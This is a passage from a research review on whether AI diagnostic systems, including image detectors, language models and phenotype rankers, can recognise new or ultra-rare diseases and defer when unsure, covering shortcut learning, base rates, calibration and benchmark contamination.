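Even the modest scores may partly reflect where the images came from rather than signs of disease. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took COVID-19 images from one source and comparison images from another. In *COVID-19-CT-CXR* (2020), a detector trained on 37,829 X-rays without COVID-19 reached an AUROC of 0.828. Its COVID-19 images came from journal articles and the others from a US National Institutes of Health archive, and printed images differ from hospital files in many ways unrelated to the lungs.

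DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that systems trained to recognise COVID-19 relied on such differences and failed in new hospitals. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, measured how well networks could perform using only one of two such differences, sharpness or contrast. They split 46,894 normal X-rays at random and changed the sharpness of one half, so a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn about sharpness but not disease. They trained another network on contrast in the same way.

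The researchers then applied both networks to COVIDx, the public collection from which Khan and colleagues took their images. Sharpness alone separated COVID-19 from the rest with an AUROC of 0.84, and contrast alone with 0.81. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the same networks scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

Both COVIDx figures are higher than the autoencoder's 0.765, but the comparison is rough because Zhang, Griner and colleagues used a much larger version of COVIDx from 2022. Unlike an ordinary classifier, an autoencoder trained on healthy images also can't learn which image source goes with COVID-19. But a difference in sharpness could still change how well the autoencoder rebuilds an image, so part of its score may reflect the source.

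Zhang, Xie and colleagues' main test is less open to bias from differences in where and when images were taken, since its patients and controls came from one group of six institutions in the same month. Their second test, on 493 COVID-19 images from a public collection, is harder to trust. Sensitivity was 94.9%, up from 71.7% in the main test, but those patients may have been sicker, or the images may have looked unusual for other reasons.

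Data from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system, are a useful benchmark because the COVID-19 patients and the comparison patients came from the same hospitals and months. A model trained on 8,733 of the system's COVID-19 X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.78 there and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test images and about 0.6 elsewhere. Because training on thousands of labelled examples yielded only 0.78 on carefully matched data, a figure of 0.83 without any examples probably reflects an easier comparison group, a difference between sources, or both.

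Recognising further cases of a new disease is much easier once someone has identified it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing skin disease diagnosis*, added 50 mpox photographs to the training data of a model for common skin diseases. The model then ranked mpox first for 61.8% of 170 mpox images, with an AUROC of 0.982. Adapting a model this quickly helps in the second month of an outbreak, after people have identified the disease and collected the first photographs.

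### Language models on outbreak diseases

Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, studied how to decide whether a patient's illness is viral, a step that comes before any diagnosis. The answer affects who gets isolated, tested or given antibiotics. From 13,628 first visits to four Nigerian hospitals, the researchers selected 481 patients with a confirmed viral infection, 674 with at least five negative viral tests and no positive one, and 674 with malaria. They held out a fifth of these patients as a test set.

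Four openly available language models, given each patient's symptoms, vital signs and exposures, did no better than random guessing. A random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, was right 79% of the time after training on the other patients, with an AUROC of 0.84. The clinicians' first guesses were right 54.8% of the time. About 74% of the selected patients did not have a viral infection, so answering "non-viral" every time would have beaten the clinicians and come close to the random forest. The AUROC is therefore a better guide than accuracy.

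The prompt told the models to answer "unknown" when the data were insufficient, but they rarely did. When Luebbert and colleagues included the random forest's prediction in the prompt, the models improved but remained less accurate than the forest alone, because they sometimes overrode its predictions.

The researchers also retrained a small model, Gemma, by rewarding good predictions. Its AUROC rose from 0.42 to 0.66 and its accuracy from 26% to 68%, still below the 74% for always answering "non-viral". But its stated probabilities moved to extremes near 5% and 95%, because the published reward formula, apart from a tiny correction, simplifies to the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If 60% of patients with a certain record have a viral infection, stating a probability near 100% earns a higher average reward than stating 60%.

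| Stated probability of a viral infection | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 |

Overstating confidence produces a higher score, so the training improved the labels but made the confidence estimates less reliable, and a system would need those estimates to decide when to defer. The logarithmic loss used in most classifiers doesn't have this flaw, because it penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

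The four language models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study excluded closed models, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the best systems of late 2026 would perform. The data also don't fully support the title's claim, because hepatitis B was over-represented among the viral cases and every virus in the study was already known.

Nguyen, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models*, took early case reports of COVID-19, mpox and Zika, removed the explicit diagnostic terms, and asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each described a disease of pandemic potential. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest sensitivity across the three diseases. GPT-5 was inconsistent and did poorly on mpox. The sample was small, and a hospital would also want to know the false-positive rate, since a model that answered "yes" to every report would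 have 100% sensitivity.

### Why a known disease can't test novelty

A model may still recognise a disease it was trained on when the diagnosis is removed from a case report. An early COVID-19 report, for example, may describe a pneumonia patient with a link to a market in Wuhan. Even without that link, the symptoms and scans match descriptions in a huge number of later texts. A correct answer may therefore show only that the model recognised COVID-19, which no doctor could have done in December 2019. Nguyen, Rao and colleagues list the use of known diseases among their study's limitations. Failures are more informative, because a model that misses mpox despite being trained on texts about it can't be relied on to notice a disease absent from its training data.

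A fair test needs a disease that is absent from the model's training data. One way to ensure this is to use events after the training cut-off, as the bacterial benchmark did with discovery dates. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* (Martinez, Rozova and colleagues, 2026), a review of infectious disease surveillance, describes a partial example. Researchers tested Med-MLLM, a model for medical images and text, on data from the Omicron variant when it was new, and it performed well. However, they had already adapted the model to COVID-19, so only the variant was new. Diseases new to medicine are rare, and reports about them soon enter the next model's training data, so each one can be used for this kind of test only briefly.

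Alternatively, researchers could invent a disease. They would write patient records that no known diagnosis explains, have specialists confirm this, and score the model on whether it reports that none fits. They would also need to include records of known diseases with unusual presentations, because otherwise a model that called every strange case a new disease would pass. Neither Luebbert's team nor Nguyen's included an invented disease or one discovered after the models' training. Their results show how language models handle known outbreak diseases, but not how they would handle a new one.

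### One new case in a thousand patients

Suppose a better detector existed, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that one patient in 1,000 had a new disease. Among 100,000 patients, 100 would have it and the detector would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 10% of the other 99,900, which is 9,990 people. The share of correct alarms would be

90 / (90 + 9,990) = 0.9%.

A doctor would see about 111 false alarms for every real one. Higher sensitivity would barely help. Even if the detector found all 100 patients, only 1.0% of its alarms would be real. Specificity and prevalence matter far more, as the next table shows for a detector with 90% sensitivity.

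| New cases among patients | Alarms correct at 90% specificity | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 48% | 90% |

The published detectors fall well short of this. At the sensitivity and specificity that Zhang, Xie and colleagues reported, about 0.3% of alarms would be correct if one patient in 1,000 had the disease. The problem didn't show up in their study because half of the test patients had COVID-19.

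Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how clinicians respond to them. Asking 112 patients about recent travel to find one case might be worthwhile, but isolating all 112 would quickly fill a hospital. The first days of an outbreak are the worst time for such a detector because the new disease is rarest then.

### Clusters of cases

The calculation treats each patient separately, but infections spread between people, so several odd cases in one place are stronger evidence of a new disease than the same number scattered across a country. Suppose 20 patients from one neighbourhood visit a hospital in a week. The detector above would flag two of them on average if none had a new disease, and about eight if eight had it. If none had it, eight or more flags would occur by chance only about once in 2,400 such groups.

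That assumes the false alarms are independent, and often they aren't. A flu season or a new scanner can produce many in the same week. A system that searches thousands of groups will also find some coincidences, so it has to correct for the number of groups it searches.

*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes MUSES, a system that looks for emerging health threats in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. It first learns 25 common themes, such as cough with fever, from past notes. It then learns 25 more from recent notes, chosen to differ as much as possible from the old ones. It looks for a surge in any new theme by hospital, time of arrival, age group and sex, and uses random simulations to check whether the largest surge could be due to chance.

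Staff at New York City's health department rated clusters found in records from 53 hospitals, without knowing which came from MUSES and which from an older method that counts unusual words. Of the 500 highest-scoring clusters from each method, 320 (64%) from MUSES and 246 (49%) from the older method reflected a real health event. Many of these events, such as car accidents, were of no use to the department. The staff rated 26 of MUSES's top 200 clusters (13%) as highly relevant. That yield is far higher than the single-patient detector's 0.9%, although a relevant cluster could involve smoke inhalation rather than an infection.

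MUSES did less well on COVID-19. Nobles and colleagues ran it on notes from March to June 2020, and at least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters came from the pandemic. The earliest clear pandemic cluster dates from 18 March, more than two weeks after the city confirmed its first case. By then some nurses were writing "covid" or "coronavirus" in their notes. Martinez and colleagues describe this as detection at an early stage, which seems too favorable. Most COVID-19 symptoms were common, so a few extra patients with a cough and fever can go unnoticed within an existing theme.

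Another system that Martinez and colleagues review looks for days when known diseases can't explain patients' findings. It estimates how well each patient's findings fit several known illnesses and compares the day's total with those of the previous 60 days. If a mismatch that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, the system marks an "unusual day". Chance alone would produce three or four such days a year, so a run of them serves as the warning. In old records, the method detected an outbreak of enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus, that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had also detected.

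A third system combines the two levels. It classifies each patient's infection as known or unknown, then checks whether the infectious cases cluster in time and space. Its average accuracy for emerging infections was 90.4% on 93,555 records, 40% of which were for infectious diseases. As the base-rate calculation shows, accuracy on such a mix is a poor guide to how many alarms would be correct in an ordinary clinic.

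### Who should receive the alarm

An alarm about one patient should go to the doctor treating that patient, who can isolate them, ask about contacts and order a test that doesn't presuppose a cause. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* points out that routine laboratory tests can't detect pathogens nobody has identified yet, and that an individual physician may not recognize the importance of an isolated case. The doctor therefore also needs somewhere to report the case.

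An alarm about a cluster should go to the local public health authority. If four hospitals each have two unexplained cases of pneumonia, an authority that collects data from all four can see the eight cases together. It may be no better than the model at naming a new disease, but it can interview patients, warn other hospitals and arrange sequencing.

New York's department already receives daily data from all 53 emergency departments. Nobles and colleagues propose running MUSES each morning on the previous 24 hours of data, which takes up to half an hour, and having an epidemiologist spend a few minutes reviewing the top clusters. In a nine-month trial on past records, staff reviewed five clusters per day from each of two versions, only one of which learned from their feedback. That version found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for the other. It also showed staff only 3 clusters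 of a kind they had asked to ignore, compared with 78 for the other.

Limiting the list to five a day works like a coverage limit in selective prediction, with the threshold set by how much the staff can investigate. A real outbreak could rank sixth and be left off the list. Nobles and colleagues recommend keeping the existing systems for reporting known diseases alongside MUSES. They also warn against treating a day without clusters as evidence that nothing is spreading, because many sick people never go to an emergency department.

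## Language models and phenotype rankers on rare genetic diseases

Most rare genetic diseases, unlike a new pathogen, are already catalogued. A diagnostic system has to find the right entry among thousands and recognise when it has probably failed. Phenotype rankers search the catalogue directly, while language models answer from what they learned in training. Results differ between studies on which does better, largely because the studies test the systems on different patients and give them different information.

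### Searching a catalogue and answering from memory

A phenotype ranker takes a list of the patient's findings, coded in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of about 18,000 abnormalities. The terms form a hierarchy, so "absence seizure" also counts as "seizure". The ranker compares the list with a profile of each disease and gives more weight to findings that occur in few diseases. A common weight is the negative logarithm of the fraction of diseases that have the finding.

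Suppose a catalogue has profiles of 8,000 diseases. Seizures appear in 2,000 of them, short stature in 1,600 and an unusual bone abnormality in 8. With natural logarithms, the weights are 1.39, 1.61 and 6.91. For a patient with all three findings, a disease that matches only the seizures and short stature scores 3.00, and a disease that matches only the bone abnormality scores 6.91. The second disease ranks higher, and a doctor can see that the bone abnormality is the reason.

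Exomiser, a ranker that diagnostic laboratories use widely, compares patients with human disease profiles. According to *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, it can also compare them with mice and other organisms that have known gene defects, and use data on which proteins interact. It normally receives the patient's DNA variants too. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, cite a test in which Exomiser, with DNA data, ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases. Most comparisons with language models leave out the DNA data, so they understate how well Exomiser performs in ordinary use.

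A language model can read the same list of findings, or the whole medical record, and write the names of diseases. It can suggest a disease missing from a ranker's catalogue, but it can also invent one. Researchers then have to match each name to a catalogue entry, and their rules for a match differ. Reese and colleagues accepted "geleophysic dysplasia" when the patient had geleophysic dysplasia 2, while some other teams required the exact subtype.

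A ranker scores every disease on one scale, so a hospital can use the margin between the top two scores to decide when the ranker should defer. A language model that lists five diseases provides no such scores, so researchers usually ask it to state its confidence instead.

### Accuracy by rarity

Jiang and colleagues tested language models and phenotype rankers on the same patients. They sampled 2,000 of the 10,374 records in Phenopacket Store, a public collection that curators built from published case reports. Of these patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, meaning one that affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000. Every system received only the patients' findings, described in standard terms. The language models had to name five diseases and state a confidence for each.

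The table gives Recall@1, the share of patients for whom the first suggestion was right. "Less rare" means a disease affecting at least 1 person in 100,000.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2% to 40.6% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| Five medical models | 35.6% to 46.9% | 3.6% to 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
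| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, without DNA data | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| The researchers' own ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Medical training helped less than model size. The best medical model reached 7.6% on ultra-rare diseases, half the rate of the weakest DeepSeek configuration. Reasoning helped less than the table suggests, because the model with reasoning on returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the other 90 were harder cases. Among patients with usable answers both with and without reasoning, the gain was 1.9 points. Exomiser's figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, since in this test it had to rank the right gene first, not the right disease.

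A few well-known diseases account for much of the difference between the columns. Neurofibromatosis type 1 makes up 35% of the less-rare cases in the full collection, and five diseases make up 60%. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stayed between 1.3% and 4.9%. They still did worse on ultra-rare diseases, but by a factor of two to six rather than nine or more.

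Rarity may also be a proxy for how little has been written about a disease. *RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 49,760 cases covering 4,597 diseases, all from published case reports. According to Jiang and colleagues, accuracy in that test tracked how often a disease is mentioned in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, but did not fall as prevalence fell. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by pairing less-rare and ultra-rare diseases that had similar numbers of cases in their own collection. The accuracy gap remained, but they found only 13 matched pairs. The distinction matters for deferral because a hospital can look up how many papers mention a disease the model has suggested, but not how many mention the patient's actual disease.

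Models may have learned more about these diseases than their diagnoses suggest. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested how well six models could list the typical findings and causal genes of 10,892 diseases. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 recalled over 60% of the known gene links, but all the models were poor at listing the exact findings. When the phenotype ranker LIRICAL used the models' lists in place of the curated profiles, it ranked diseases almost as well for 8,000 patients from published reports, even though the models' direct diagnoses were much weaker. Part of the models' difficulty may therefore lie in comparing a patient with thousands of diseases, which a ranker does systematically. However, the models may have learned some of the findings they listed from the same case reports that described the test patients.

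### When the patient's own case report is in the catalogue

Case reports can also inflate a ranker's measured accuracy. When a paper describes a patient with a rare disease, curators may turn the patient into a test case and also add the patient's findings to the disease's profile. The ranker then compares the patient with a profile based partly on the same patient.

*Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much phenotype rankers benefit when a disease's profile draws on the test patient's own paper. In about 75% of the cases in Phenopacket Store, the correct disease's profile cited that paper, and in 20% the whole profile was based on it. Removing the entries supported only by the patient's paper reduced the Recall@1 of two existing rankers on 2,227 test cases, from 44.8% to 12.2% for Phenomizer and from 48.7%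 to 17.2% for LIRICAL.

Removing the profile entries that came from the patient's own paper cut the ranker's accuracy from 42.4% to 19.4%. To check whether removing any part of a profile would lower accuracy, the researchers took 597 cases and removed the same number of similar entries that came from other papers, and accuracy hardly changed.

The ranker's 25.6% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison already includes such a correction. These results for ultra-rare diseases show that it is uncertain how much to correct.

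| Test of the researchers' ranker | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| Full profiles | 49.4% |
| Without entries that only the patient's paper supports | 25.6% |
| Without any entry that the patient's paper supports | 5.2% |
| 243 patients from three independent collections | 23.0% |

The milder correction probably removes too little. A single curator account created 98.7% of the patient records and also contributed about 21,800 entries to the disease profiles, so entries from other papers may reflect the same person's choices. The stricter correction removes too much, because it deletes well-established findings whenever the patient's paper mentions them. Results from the independent collections suggest that the true figure is nearer the upper one, but they vary. The ranker was right for 21 of 39 patients in one collection and for none of 27 in another.

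This uncertainty extends to the confident answers. The ranker's accuracy on its most confident tenth was 81% under the milder correction but 12.3% under the stricter one. Under both, diagnoses for the patients selected by the margin were 2.4 to 3.3 times as accurate as average, but a hospital that wants to endorse a diagnosis needs to know the accuracy itself.

It is also unclear whether rankers beat the larger language models on ultra-rare diseases. The ranker's lead in the table, 25.6% to 22.4%, could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues also tested 2,441 ultra-rare cases in which none of the matching findings came from the patient's own paper. The ranker was right in 9.7% of these cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 19.3%. However, the diseases in this group had thinner profiles, which puts a ranker at a particular disadvantage.

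Nobody has made an equivalent correction for the language models in these tests, although their training data probably includes many of the same case reports. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that this exposure affects scores. It tested ten models on 360 public radiology teaching cases and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones. On the hospital cases, when given only the patient's history, seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases.

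A model that had read the teaching cases would probably show this pattern. But the two sets also contained different diseases and used different official lists to define "rare", and teaching cases tend to have clearer signs. Language does not seem to be the cause, because translating the Chinese histories into English lowered every model's average score.

### How far stated confidence tracks correctness

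Deferral depends on whether the system's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Among the small models, the larger ones did this much better. On ultra-rare diseases, the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.509 for separating the two, which is close to guessing. Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.777 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 0.905.

The 32B model was nevertheless badly overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 42 percentage points on less-rare diseases and 73 on ultra-rare ones. A doctor who took its percentages literally would therefore be misled most on ultra-rare diseases, where a warning would be most useful. Another common confidence signal, the average probability the model gave to each word of its answer, tended to be higher for correct answers on less-rare diseases (AUROC 0.79) but higher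 for wrong answers on ultra-rare ones (AUROC 0.36).

The stated confidence values were also too coarse for a fine threshold. The four small models that Jiang and colleagues examined most closely used only 5 to 14 distinct values. For Llama, the smallest group that a threshold could separate covered 92% of the patients, and 5% of its answers in that group were right. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the smallest such group covered 16% of patients, and the model was right on 16% of them. Qwen's discrimination was good, but the accuracy ceiling still ruled out a reliable group of that size.

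The larger DeepSeek models did much better. When Jiang and colleagues broke ties in their favour, the models' most confident tenth of answers on ultra-rare diseases were right about 69% to 79% of the time, close to the results from the ranker's margin. With ties broken at random, only one of the three configurations still reached 50%. A hospital cannot break ties in the model's favour, because it doesn't know which answers are right.

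Clinicians already use Exomiser, and its accuracy among selected patients depended heavily on the signal used to select them. Its overall accuracy on ultra-rare diseases was 13.3%. Among the tenth of patients with the widest margin between the first two genes, it was 29.0% (confidence interval 17.7% to 42.7%). The top score could not single out a tenth of patients because 228 were tied at the cut-off. Depending on which of them a hospital picked, accuracy would have been between 0% and 4.3%. Exomiser also reports a p-value meant to show how surprising a match is, but accuracy among the tenth of patients with the best p-values was 7.5%, below the overall rate.

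At 29.0%, about seven in ten of the endorsed genes would still be wrong. The margin could help a specialist decide which suggestions to check first, but it does not justify skipping the specialist's review.

### Who gets a confident answer

Jiang and colleagues' ranker never gave a confident answer for the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings, although its first suggestion was right nearly as often for them as for patients with eight to eleven. This affects patients at a first appointment, those seeing a generalist, and those in health systems that don't routinely record findings in standard terms. A reliable early suggestion could also save these patients the most time.

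In the full set of ultra-rare cases, the tenth of patients with the widest margins had an average of 15.3 recorded findings, compared with 9.0 for the rest. Many findings together supported their diagnoses, so the confident answers were not limited to patients with one unmistakable sign. A specialist who has examined a patient thoroughly tends to produce such a record, so the margin partly measures how much work doctors have already done.

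Jiang and colleagues tried adjusting the score for how much was recorded about each patient. The best adjustment lowered accuracy in the most confident tenth from 81.0% to 70.7%. The adjustment has little benefit if patients without a marker still see the same specialist equally soon. But if staff use the marker to decide who is seen first, the unadjusted score puts the least-examined patients last.

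The benchmark records are fuller than those from a typical first visit because curators compiled them after the diagnosis. To simulate sparser records, the researchers removed the most informative findings from each one and reran the systems. This is a harsh test because real records may instead lack less important findings.

| Ultra-rare diseases | All findings | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
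| Ranker, all patients | 25.6% | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| Ranker, widest-margin tenth | 82.8% | 62.4% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning, all patients | 18.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Answers that passed a threshold chosen on complete records would thus be right far less often than expected when records were incomplete. The language model's confidence became less reliable by a wider margin than the ranker's score margin did. With 30% of the findings removed, the language model's most confident answers were right 21.5% of the time.

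Some wrong diagnoses do less harm than others. When Jiang and colleagues applied one margin rule to all 2,000 patients, 200 diagnoses passed, of which 58 were wrong. In 15 of the 58, the suggested disease would have led to a genetic test likely to find the true one. But 7 of those 15 confused a dominant form of a disease with a recessive form, so a family could have received the wrong estimate of the risk to future children.

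### Choosing between a ranker and a language model

Since the two kinds of system fail on different patients, a hospital could run both and choose between them case by case. This is learning to defer, with a second program in place of the expert. On ultra-rare diseases, Jiang and colleagues found that a perfect chooser between their ranker and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have been right 39.2% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ranker alone. The chooser they trained improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

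Jiang, Peng and colleagues, from the same research group, had more success a month later. Their system weights each patient's two lists by how clearly the leading diseases stand out, how far the lists agree and how well the findings support each candidate. On the corrected Phenopacket Store test, Phenomizer alone reached 12.2%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone 16.6% and the combination 21.8%. The researchers had trained the system on eight other language models, so it needed no labelled examples from DeepSeek.

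A version of the later system that picked one list per patient instead of merging the lists did almost as well, at 19.6% compared with 20.0% when averaged over the eight models, so merging was not the main source of the gain. A more likely reason is that Jiang, Peng and colleagues started from a weaker ranker, which left more room for improvement. Their system also had more information about how well the catalogue supported the language model's suggestions, and removing that information lowered its score by 2.2 points.

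The results suggest that a disease's rank on Phenomizer's list may help show when the combined system should defer. When the system moved a disease ranked second to tenth on that list into first place, it was right 52.7% of the time. When it chose a disease from outside Phenomizer's first 100, it was right only 10.3% of the time. Suggestions from outside the first 100 come without matched findings for a doctor to check, so they are good candidates for review. Withholding all of them would have removed 9.2% of the correct diagnoses.

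Agreement between the ranker and the language model can also help judge whether the model is right. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the ranker's support for the model's first suggestion predicted whether that suggestion was correct, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.92 on ultra-rare diseases across the six models tested. It was a better predictor than whether the ranker had solved the case itself. Agreement can't protect against misdiagnosis when a disease is missing from both the ranker's catalogue and the model's training, because both systems may then agree on the nearest familiar disease.

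### Why the published comparisons disagree

Reese and colleagues tested seven language models on 5,213 cases from an earlier version of Phenopacket Store, in a study whose journal version appeared in February 2026. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the team's own model, RareSeek-R1, with others on hospital records. *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a physician on 152 Chinese cases. RARE Daily, a news service for the rare disease community, describes a comparison of five physicians with DeepRare, a language model system that can use outside tools.

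| Study | Information provided | Language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | listed findings | o1-preview, 23.6% | Exomiser, 35.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | listed findings | GPT-5, 35.3% | Exomiser, 23.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | full hospital records | GPT-5, 57.8% | Exomiser, 4.6% |
| Ao and colleagues | history, examination and routine tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 78.9% | one nephrologist, 26.3% |
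| RARE Daily on DeepRare | listed findings | DeepRare, 64.4% | five physicians, 54.6% |

Ao and colleagues counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first five suggestions, while the other rows show results for the first suggestion only. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first suggestion was right in 64.5% of their cases.

The form of the input explains much of the disagreement. Exomiser could not read the hospital records in the third row, so Yang and colleagues used another program to extract the findings, and it picked up many irrelevant ones. In a different set of the hospital records, they kept only findings known to fit the confirmed diagnosis. Among patients with more than four such findings, the share whose correct disease appeared in Exomiser's top five rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. A hospital could not filter findings this way without already knowing the diagnosis, but the result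 shows how much Exomiser depends on careful recording.

Language models are less accurate when they get only the extracted findings that a phenotype ranker uses. RareSeek-R1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 68.4% of cases with the full records and in 19.2% with only the extracted findings. For RaDaR, the rare disease model from Chen and colleagues, the share of cases with the correct diagnosis in the first five suggestions fell from 66.9% to 35.1% at one hospital and from 72.6% to 28.6% at another. The full text preserves imaging, treatment responses and the order of events. But Yang and colleagues also list patients' own genetic findings among the useful details that extraction misses, so some of the records may have come close to stating the diagnosis.

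The timing of the record matters for the same reason. In RareArena, GPT-4o's top diagnosis was correct in 33.1% of cases before confirmatory tests and in 64.2% with complete information. *RareLens* (2026) reports a similar rise for GPT-5 on 8,567 cases, from 57.1% at the first visit to 81.0% once follow-up results were available. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use in deciding when a system should defer, unless it is reported with the stage at which the doctor would consult the system.

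The mix of diseases also differs between studies. Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of rare disease diagnosis found an average Recall@1 of 43.3% across 19 results from 15 studies. The average was 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, where 53% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and 52.0% on RareBench, where 29% do. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because models reached only 16% to 20% on a third collection with about the same share of these diseases as RareBench. That collection had one patient per disease, while parts of RareBench include many patients with the same disease, so a few well-known diseases can raise RareBench's average.

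A narrow lead can reverse when the scoring rules change. Chen and colleagues found that RaDaR beat Exomiser and other rankers on the 5,213 cases that Reese and colleagues had used, listing the right disease among its first five suggestions in 48.2% of cases. In Reese and colleagues' own test, Exomiser listed the right disease among its first three suggestions in 46.3% of cases and among its first ten in 58.5%. Its top-five figure must lie between those two and may well exceed RaDaR's 48.2%. Contamination also complicates the comparison, because Reese and colleagues did not remove the patients' own papers from the disease profiles, and RaDaR trained on tens of thousands of published case reports.

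Ao and colleagues recruited three experienced nephrologists for their comparison with physicians, but two withdrew because the cases were so complex. The remaining one had to diagnose metabolic, neurological and autoimmune diseases as well as kidney diseases, and sometimes could not offer five suggestions. That nephrologist's 26.3% shows how a specialist does outside their field, so it is evidence only about referral to the wrong specialist. The DeepRare comparison, in which DeepRare led by about 10 percentage points, was fairer because its five physicians each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases and could use search engines. However, the physicians also had to work from structured lists, without examining or questioning the patients.

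### Newer models

Many of the published figures are for models several generations old. Eleven of the 19 results in the meta-analysis came from systems built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the best model in Reese and colleagues' study dates from September 2024. Jiang and colleagues' two 2026 studies included recent DeepSeek models and Google's small open MedGemma models, but none of the large proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

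On *KlinikeBench* (2026), a general diagnostic test, newer models named the right diagnosis more often: GPT-4o-mini in 51.4% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 74.2%, GPT-6 Astra in 87.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 90.7%. On the benchmark's strict overall measure, Opus 5.5 passed only 28.8% of the time. The paper does not break down the scores by disease rarity, so they don't show how much of the improvement extends to ultra-rare diseases.

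The newest models would probably do better than the 22.4% that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached on ultra-rare diseases. Higher accuracy would improve the best result a confidence threshold could achieve, but a hospital would still have to check whether the model is more confident in its correct diagnoses of these diseases than in its wrong ones. For that, it would need recent patients whose case reports were not published before the model's training ended, with records from the stage of care at which doctors would use the system.

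## Tests in which the right answer is missing or the evidence is too thin

Testing a model on recent patients with confirmed diagnoses would show how often its confident answers are right, but wouldn't fully test whether it defers when it should. All of these patients had a known disease and, eventually, enough evidence to diagnose it. Hospitals also see patients whose disease the model can't name, and patients whose records are still too thin to support any diagnosis. Several recent studies imitate these situations by taking an ordinary medical question and removing either the right answer or part of the evidence.

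### Why ordinary exams reward guessing

Most medical benchmarks for language models are multiple-choice exams in which one of the options is always right. They typically give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Deferring then has the same loss as a mistake, so the confidence threshold under Chow's rule is zero and the best policy is to answer every question. A model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. A model can also find the right answer by ruling out the other three options, even if it could not have named that answer unaided.

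The MetaMedQA exam includes questions that have no right option and questions that nobody can answer. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) used it to show that models with expert-level exam scores often failed to identify either kind. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of 1,373 MetaMedQA questions, argues that spotting a missing answer, spotting an unanswerable question, abstaining, and assigning lower confidence to wrong answers may be separate abilities. If so, a good result on one is weak evidence of ability in the others.

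### Removing the right option

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they put at a random position among the options. The models had to choose an option and state their confidence.

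| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Abstained, right option removed | Confidence, right option removed | Wrong with confidence above 80%, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
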